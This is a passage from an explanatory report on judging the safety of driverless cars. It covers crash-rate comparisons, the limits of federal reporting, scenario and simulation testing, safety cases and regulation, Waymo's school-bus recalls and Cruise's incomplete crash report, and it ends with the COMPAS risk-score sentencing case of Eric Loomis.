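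The overall figure is more robust. The combined human rate gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where people drive a great deal and Waymo had barely started, but weighting the cities by Waymo's own miles hardly changes the result, giving a reduction of 67%.

A bigger worry is the researchers' judgement in the third step, where they excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 reported driverless crashes as too minor. About 139 of those 308 would have to be restored for Waymo to match the human rate. Federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes excluded across all companies. If that share applies to Waymo, restoring its crashes with police involvement would raise its count to about 113, and its crash rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

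Waymo supplied the mileage figure, and no federal rule required the company to publish it. But the 64 crashes would match the human rate only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles, a third of the distance it claimed.

The results for particular kinds of crash are less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human-driven cars, but the margin of error just includes no difference. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly above the human rate, but the margin of error runs from 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many, so the study doesn't show whether cyclists were safer around Waymo's cars.

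### Waymo's own figures, and what they leave open

Waymo publishes its own comparison and updates it regularly. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is more than five times the distance in the insurers' study. The rates below are per million miles on ordinary streets and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

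| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

With the extra distance, researchers can answer some questions that they couldn't with the insurers' study. In Austin, where Waymo has driven 21 million miles, its injury crashes are 84% below the benchmark. Waymo's cars were in nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. The smallest improvement was in rear-end collisions, which were 48% below the benchmark and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

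Waymo lists the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check its classifications. It also publishes its miles by location and its benchmark data. Outsiders can therefore rerun the whole comparison, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the report in time. A few missing cases could change the percentage noticeably, though dozens would have to be missing to erase the difference.

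The page has no separate figure for deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and the insurers' data allow a rough check. In the four cities they cover, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national figure of 1.2 deaths partly because it counts every driver in a fatal crash, and a crash that kills one person often involves two or more drivers.

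At that rate, human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles in the insurers' study, with about a one-in-three chance of being in none. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes in that study therefore proves little. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six. To pass the 95% test at that distance, a fleet could have no more than one fatal crash. A fleet with a true rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of passing.

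Waymo may be fairly close to an answer on deaths. It says it will publish the comparison once its calculations show that its cars could have driven enough miles. Setting that condition in advance is good practice because it makes it harder to time the comparison for when the results look good. In the meantime, Waymo could publish the number of fatal crashes. Outsiders can already look for them in the federal reports, which record the worst injury in each crash.

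For now, Waymo cites simulations as evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights would never cause many of these crashes. The second is more informative if the simulated cars behave like real ones.

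### Which human drivers?

The two studies agree on the direction but use very different benchmarks. These are their rates of injury crashes for human drivers, per million miles:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

Unlike the insurers' researchers, Waymo raises its benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, this correction is enough to account for almost the whole difference. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and underreporting probably varies between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

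The difference in San Francisco has another explanation. The insurers' researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crowded streets have more crashes per mile, so Waymo's method is fairer for taxis that spend the day downtown. It is also more complicated and requires the company to make more choices.

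Waymo's conclusion doesn't depend on those choices. Even compared with the insurers' much lower four-city average of 1.49, its rate of 0.67 means 55% fewer injury crashes. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that the insurers' researchers would have screened out. The number of crashes prevented is less certain. In a September 2026 statement, Waymo called it "unequivocal" that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The company subtracted its injury crashes from the number expected at the benchmark rate and assumed that each prevented crash would have injured at least one person. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the same subtraction gives about 510.

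Some differences in driving conditions are harder to correct. Crash rates are higher late at night, but public mileage figures for human drivers are yearly averages, so neither study could adjust for time of day. In the insurers' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the comparison understates their advantage. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. If its cars keep to slower roads, that may explain some of the reduction in injuries. None of the cities gets much snow, so the results can't be applied to driving in a Minnesota winter.

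Driverless cars also travel empty, between passengers or on the way to charge, when there is nobody inside to be hurt. In the insurers' study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers on board. Waymo answers that its airbags open even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injury crashes did. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

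A less obvious mistake is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the human rate of 1.9 crashes makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it should.

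The average for human drivers is in one respect easy to beat, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, since nobody knows how many miles they drive, but they can compare Waymo with people in newer cars, which have better safety equipment. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. As Teoh and colleagues point out, beating human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", and how much better it should be is partly a question of values.

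### Comparing crashes without knowing the miles

Researchers can learn something about the other companies from the kinds of crashes their cars have. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, drawn from every company that reports to the government, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used a large language model to sort the crashes, based on the companies' descriptions, into the categories that federal researchers use for human drivers. Because reporting rules differ, Jang repeated the comparison with several definitions of a reportable crash and claimed a difference only if it appeared under all of them.

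Two differences remained. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was also smaller, at between 19% and 56% of the human share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Among human drivers the two are equally common, since every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

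The finding on single-vehicle crashes is more secure because Jang could check the model's sorting against other fields in the federal records, and the model's mistakes made the difference look smaller than it was. No field in the records identifies crashes across a turning vehicle's path, so the finding on those crashes depends more on the model having sorted them correctly from their descriptions.

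These results describe the mix of crashes, not how many there are. A fleet that had twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix. The comparison includes every company, but Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in it.

Jang also found traps in the federal data that could mislead anyone who uses them casually:

- Waymo and Cruise, a rival that stopped running driverless cars in 2023, described the same situation differently. For a car with nobody in it to drive, Waymo entered "none" as the type of operator and Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
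- Companies tow their own cars for reasons other than damage, such as a sensor that needs recalibrating. In 791 crashes only the driverless car was towed away, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash makes driverless cars look much worse at reversing than they are.
- Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. But when the driverless car had people in it the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity.

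### What the federal order doesn't ask for

All of these studies use reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021. The order covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency issued the order as an enforcement tool, to learn of crashes quickly and decide which to investigate. Before the order, it often learned of crashes from the news.

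The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, or how many of those miles are driverless. Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles, but other companies do not. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that this makes it impossible to know how common crashes are for their vehicles. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars. The cars' crash rate would be twice the study's human average if they had driven 5 million miles, but half that average if they had driven 20 million.

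Mileage alone wouldn't be enough to show that a driverless car is safer. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report both their miles and each time the automation disengaged. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these reports can't be used to rank companies, because each company chose its own routes and testing strategy. A company that tested on quiet suburban roads could report fewer disengagements than one that tested in central San Francisco, even if its software was worse.

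The crash reports also leave out details that researchers need. They don't record whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control at the moment of impact, or distinguish between someone who steers the car remotely and someone who only gives it advice. Companies black out parts of nearly all the written descriptions and black out some entirely.

In June 2025, NHTSA raised the order's threshold for reporting property damage and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. These changes bring the reports closer to what human drivers tell the police, and should spare researchers much of the sorting that Teoh and colleagues did by hand. They also lower the number of crash reports, so a fall after that date isn't evidence of safer cars. NHTSA received 517 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, but nobody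 can turn that into a crash rate for the industry.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising the car. They also want the reports to use the same injury scale as the police. The companies already have the mileage, so reporting it should take little work. NHTSA is drafting a regulation to make the crash-reporting requirements permanent, so it could add both requirements there.

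## How do regulators judge a driverless car before launch and after a software fix?

Crash rates come too late to judge a car that hasn't launched or a software update that has just gone out. Before launch, developers and regulators can use staged scenarios, simulation, formal rules of safe driving and written safety cases. After launch they depend on incident reports, investigations and recalls.

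### Scenario tests

A scenario test puts a car in one defined situation, such as another car cutting in just ahead, and records whether the two collide. The tester has to choose a gap small enough to be difficult but large enough that a car could avoid the collision. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used records of human driving to set the difficulty. For the cut-in, they looked at how hard drivers had braked in 11,701 real examples. Their high-risk cases require braking as hard as the hardest 1% in those records. They left out cases that were trivial or beyond anything a human driver had managed.

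They built 14 scenarios with 783 cases between them, and ran each case three times because driving software doesn't always react in the same way. One collision in any run meant failing the scenario. They tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software for driverless cars, which passed 6 of the 14. These are five of the results:

| Scenario | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
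| Pedestrian crosses away from a marked crossing | 99 | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 153 | 71% | Fail |
| Car turns left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Pedestrian uses a marked crossing | 150 | 0 | Pass |
| Traffic light | 120 | 0 | Pass |

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. By the rule of three, a car with no collisions in 150 runs could still have a collision rate of up to 2% in cases like these. A car can also pass by driving too cautiously. Autoware avoided every car that cut in, but it overreacted in 81% of those runs, and on a real road a driver behind might have hit it.

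The team also tried the method on a physical track, with a Tesla using Full Self-Driving. A dummy child crossed the road on a robotic platform low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases in two scenarios. This is encouraging but not much evidence, because a car that fails a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row.

### Simulation, and how to check a simulator

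Scenario tests cover only the dangers someone thought of. To look for others, Liu and colleagues had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has roundabouts, traffic lights and a stretch of main road. Normal traffic would have produced very few dangerous moments, so they made the simulated drivers misbehave far more often than real ones do, then corrected the results for this.

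Suppose real drivers run a red light at one crossing in 100,000, and the simulator makes this 10,000 times as frequent, or one in 10. If the software has 20 crashes with these drivers in 1,000 crossings, the tester divides that rate by 10,000 to estimate 2 crashes per million crossings. At the natural rate, 20 such crashes would take about 10 million crossings to observe.

The researchers estimated that Autoware would have 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The simulator may count bumps that nobody would report to the police, but such bumps can't explain a gap this large.

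The laps also revealed a fault that fixed scenarios would probably have missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one position, Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. The team told the developers, who fixed the fault. Other crashes happened because Autoware had the right of way and kept going until an aggressive driver was already in its path.

To check that the simulator resembled real streets, the team filled it with simulated human drivers and counted their crashes. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The mix of crash types and locations was also similar, which matters because a simulator with too many rear-end crashes and too few at junctions could still get the total right. The team had no real data on how crowded or fast the track's traffic should be. The crash records also come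 from people driving among other people, and people may behave differently around a car with nobody in it.

A larger gap is that the researchers gave Autoware the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian, which a real car would have to work out from cameras and other sensors. The crash rate therefore includes crashes caused by bad decisions but none caused by failing to notice a vehicle or pedestrian, so the complete system could do worse. The researchers also acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Their study is good evidence that outsiders can test a driverless car without access to its code, but passengers can learn little from it about the taxis now on the road.

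### A formula for safe distance

With a formal driving rule, engineers can prove something about every situation that fits its assumptions, without having to sample them. The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017. One of its rules sets the smallest distance, d, that a car may leave to the car in front:

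d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time t to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds, and the third gives its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

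Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles an hour. The car behind takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared before braking, and then brakes at 4 or more. The car in front could brake at 8. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the engineers assume that the car behind will also brake at 8, the third term falls to 27.6 and the safe distance to about 13 metres. Someone has to choose these numbers, and an optimistic choice lets a car follow about three times as closely while still obeying the formula.

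The proof also assumes that the car has measured the distance and both speeds correctly, that its brakes work as well as expected on that road surface, and that the car in front doesn't slow down faster than B, as it would if it hit a wall. RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. If all road users follow the rules and the assumptions hold, there are no collisions between them. If only the driverless car follows the rules, others can still hit it, but it won't be to blame under RSS's definition.

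That guarantee is useful, though passengers care about being hurt as well as about who is at fault. RSS partly addresses this by requiring a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. But the distance formula doesn't cover traffic law in general, so a car could keep a safe distance from everything around it while illegally passing a stopped school bus.

### Safety cases

Each of these methods covers only part of the problem, so a developer has to combine their results into an overall argument. A safety case is a written argument of this kind. It makes a claim about safety for a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

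A company might claim that its taxis are acceptably safe around stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. It might argue that a taxi will pass a stopped bus only if the software fails to recognise the bus, the car moves off too early, or a remote worker gives it bad advice. If tests show that all three failures are rare enough, and updates don't make them more common, the claim follows.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
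|---|---|
| The software recognises a stopped bus with its signals on | Error rates on recordings from many angles and in different light |
| The car stays still until the signals end | Simulated and staged stops, some with traffic waiting behind |
| Remote workers answer correctly when the software asks for help | Timed tests using recorded scenes |
| Updates don't undo any of this | The same tests, repeated before each release |

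A reviewer can object that a claim has too little evidence, for instance if the recordings include no buses at dawn. She can also object to the argument itself, perhaps because the table doesn't mention that a lorry could hide the bus's signals.

Critics often say that the people who write a safety case already want to conclude that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that supports this. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave found in his official 2009 review that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had widely assumed that a plane with such a long record was safe anyway.

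Critics usually propose that independent experts review the safety case. Such a review isn't worth much unless the reviewers have enough time, access to the raw test results, and the job of looking for ways the car could be unsafe. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it hadn't checked the work properly.

### Who has to be convinced before launch?

In the United States, a driverless car's software doesn't need federal approval before launch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution for *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) that it doesn't approve vehicles in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates possible defects later. The standards cover things like brakes and airbags, but none yet covers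 how well an automated system drives. States can add their own requirements, as California does with its permits.

A vehicle that breaks one of the older standards, for example because it has no brake pedal, needs an exemption from NHTSA before launch. The agency can grant one only if it finds that the exemption is in the public interest. Since June 2025, it has been willing to attach operating conditions that it can change as the software develops, so a company might start with a slow service in a small area and expand later. American law doesn't let the agency set conditions in advance for the same software in a car that has a brake pedal.

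In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, by contrast, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for such approvals, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. A manufacturer has to:

- run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and dealing with hazards, and have it audited;
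- show that its simulators and other test environments are credible;
- make a safety case that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human;
- fit equipment that records safety data, keep monitoring the cars in use, and report significant safety events.

The UN rules on automated driving come in two versions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one binds the countries that apply it, which also recognise each other's approvals, while the other is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. The United States voted in favour, but this commits it to little. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the template, and can give written notice if it decides it can't.

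The rules contain few fixed tests. In GlobalAutoRegs' session report *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Much therefore depends on how well each country's reviewers do their job.

American regulators are moving in nearly the opposite direction. On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, these requirements must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective tests. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Bloomberg News (*NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The agency plans to list the abilities a driverless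 car needs and then devise a repeatable test for each, much as the Michigan team did.

A company can't pass an objective test by argument alone, and outsiders can repeat the test. But a company that knows the test in advance can tune its software to pass, and the test covers only the situations it lists. The Michigan researchers randomise the traffic on their simulated laps partly to prevent such tuning. With random traffic, a car close to the pass mark could pass one day and fail the next, which is hard to reconcile with Morrison's certainty. As a compromise, a regulator could publish the scoring rules and the number of runs but draw the cases at random. A safety case can cover hazards that no standard test includes, so a regulator would do best to require both a test and a safety case.

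Morrison's agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Lawyers at the firm Sidley doubt it will, pointing out in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that the agency hasn't yet proposed a rule. Until it adopts one, federal oversight of how these cars drive will mostly happen after launch.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September it was in wide use. The software already had a feature meant to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new method and this feature together led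 cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive on while the bus was still signalling, because the software calculated that they were blocking it.

Waymo dates the first such incident to 22 September 2025. That month, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. NHTSA later said the car had come out of a side street, passed close to children getting off, and turned left across the front of the bus. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases.

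The school district in Austin had recorded 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools had reported six incidents.

Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October and sent new software to the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then every car had the new software, so the recall put the repair on the public record and let the regulator enforce it. The company said it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

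Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the company said it had updated the software. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Austin's school district had told the regulator of five such incidents in November, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving and leaving. In December, Waymo tested its cars with the district's buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

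One of these, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin. The software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

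The November fix couldn't have prevented this, because it changed how the software weighed staying still against getting out of the way. In the safety case described earlier, Waymo had repaired the second supporting claim, and the third then failed. The August release may not explain every earlier incident. Atlanta's schools had been reporting cases since May, and Waymo describes its October analysis as a response to "increased rates" of passing buses, which implies that its cars had passed buses before the increase.

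On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

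The agency's finding shows that the fix didn't end the problem, but the fix may still have reduced it. Only about nine weeks passed between the faulty software's wide release and the completed repair, while roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query opened. If the cars passed two buses a week before the repair and one a week after it, there would be 18 incidents before and 35 after. Two-thirds of the incidents would come after the fix even though it had halved the rate, and growth in Waymo's driving would push that share higher.

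Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret, because the months since March include the summer holidays and the company is cited only if somebody catches a car breaking the law. Both sides' figures would be much more informative if Waymo published how often its cars met a stopped school bus and how often they failed to wait.

### Why a good average can hide a bad habit

At the same time, Waymo was reporting 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had. This is consistent with the school-bus reports because none of the incidents in the recall caused a collision, so they didn't affect its crash rate.

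Even a much worse fault would hardly have changed the average. Suppose the fleet passes a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles without ever waiting, and hits a child on one pass in 1,000. Over 100 million miles, it would pass 10,000 buses and hit 10 children. At the rates Waymo published in 2026, its cars would have about 67 injury crashes over that distance and human drivers about 377. Adding those 10 crashes would raise Waymo's total to 77, still 80% below the human figure.

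To check one behaviour, a regulator has to count the occasions that required it. This is far easier for school-bus stops than for fatal crashes. If the cars wait properly at 300 stops in a row, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that their failure rate is below 1%, at least for stops like those. A company could stage 300 stops with a few hired buses and repeat the test after every major update.

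Axios reported that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations. That may be true, since people often break this law. In the January incident, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus weren't Waymo's. But Waymo's recall report gives no failure rate for its cars or for human drivers, although its safety board had looked at figures for human drivers before deciding on the recall. Doing better than other drivers also doesn't excuse a car from a law that requires it to stop.

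Two more recalls in 2026 concerned situations that are rare on an ordinary trip:

- On 20 April an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The software could slow for deep water on faster roads without stopping. Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather that same day, and the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported.
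- In April and May, 13 cars entered closed ramps or lanes at motorway construction sites in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes passengers who thought they were going to die. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall of 3,871 vehicles, Waymo had restricted motorway driving but was still working on a permanent fix.

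The construction-zone fault resembled the school-bus one. In some cases the software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, just as it had on not blocking a bus. Each aim is sensible but becomes dangerous when it outweighs a more important one. Testers are likely to miss such faults if they check each behaviour separately.

In both recalls, Waymo could restrict thousands of cars within hours, whereas an ordinary recall depends on owners visiting a garage. But a bad update can spread just as widely. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

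Regulators have no clear pass mark for some aspects of a car's behaviour. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was careful enough for a place where children were likely to be. Keeping to the speed limit may not have been enough, since a careful driver might have gone more slowly.

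### What Cruise left out

Investigators need to know what a car did before they can judge its behaviour, and they often have to get that information from the company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

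Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its staff played a video of the crash in meetings with officials but didn't mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection made the video hard to follow. Cruise said it had shown California's Department of Motor Vehicles the full recording, but the department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

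The following month, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how the cars respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

Cruise reported the crash, so any count of its crashes would have included it. But the company left out what the car did next, the part that revealed the defect. A researcher comparing crash rates would have noticed nothing wrong, and a safety case based on the same report would have missed a way the car could seriously injure someone.

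The penalties were small for a company of that size, but losing its permits stopped its business in California. The threat of suspension probably encourages honest reporting more than a fine does. The data recorders that the UN rules require should also help, as long as investigators can get the recordings directly rather than relying on a company's summary.

Evidence that the company doesn't control is even better. Austin's school buses have cameras that film any vehicle passing an extended stop arm, and the NTSB used video evidence to reconstruct the incident of 12 January. But there is no similar camera to film a driverless car on a flooded road at night.

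## What do courts and laws let people see and contest?

NHTSA can demand crash reports from a company and penalise it for false ones. Defendants, passengers and crash victims have no such power, and often have to go to court to learn what a system did. The court and the kind of hearing then largely determine what they can see. Wisconsin's highest court let a judge use a score that nobody in the courtroom could explain. The European Union's highest court held that a passenger who sues over a false match should normally be able to examine the rules that produced it.

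### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

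According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis could see three bar charts of his COMPAS risk scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, one of which gave his number of arrests as 12. He could correct a wrong answer, but he couldn't see how the answers produced the scores, because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated that as a trade secret. The judge had the same pages and didn't know how the scores were calculated either. Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it scored everyone the same way and then compared men with men.

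Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had used a confidential report that the defence hadn't seen. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could check the answers, and could argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong.

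Letting a defendant see only his record and his final score is a weak form of checking. If he knows that he has 12 arrests and a score of 8, he still can't tell whether the arrests added one point or five, so he can't argue that the tool gives them too much weight. He could make that argument about Ohio's tool, because its points table is published.

The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, within limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether he can safely live under supervision. The judge also has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

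- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
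- its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The higher court upheld Loomis's sentence. It concluded that the trial judge had given the COMPAS score "little or no weight", and the judge had said afterwards that he would have given the same sentence without it. Nobody could test that, because the judge couldn't sentence Loomis again without having seen the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

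*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by COMPAS's developer, equivant, emphasised that the ruling was unanimous. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but her colleagues had turned it down.

### What is wrong with the warnings?

A 2017 note in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges sceptical, because they don't show how strong the criticisms are and most judges aren't equipped to find out. Many officials and professional bodies also recommend such tools, which puts pressure on judges to use them.

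A judge who reads only that studies "have raised questions" about race is left vaguely uneasy. He doesn't learn that COMPAS had unequal false positive rates for Black and white defendants but was about equally well calibrated for both groups. The first finding might make him distrust a high score for a Black defendant, and the second might reassure him.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin didn't try to resolve such questions, saying it was in no position to judge the research. The state itself had cited a guide for courts that called COMPAS's predictive validity moderate. The guide based this on studies with results ranging from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.73.

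The limits are also hard to apply. The court forbids using the score to determine whether someone goes to prison, but it lists diverting low-risk people from prison as a proper use. If two men commit the same crime and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the score has determined which of them goes to prison.

### Why sentencing escapes the reliability hearing

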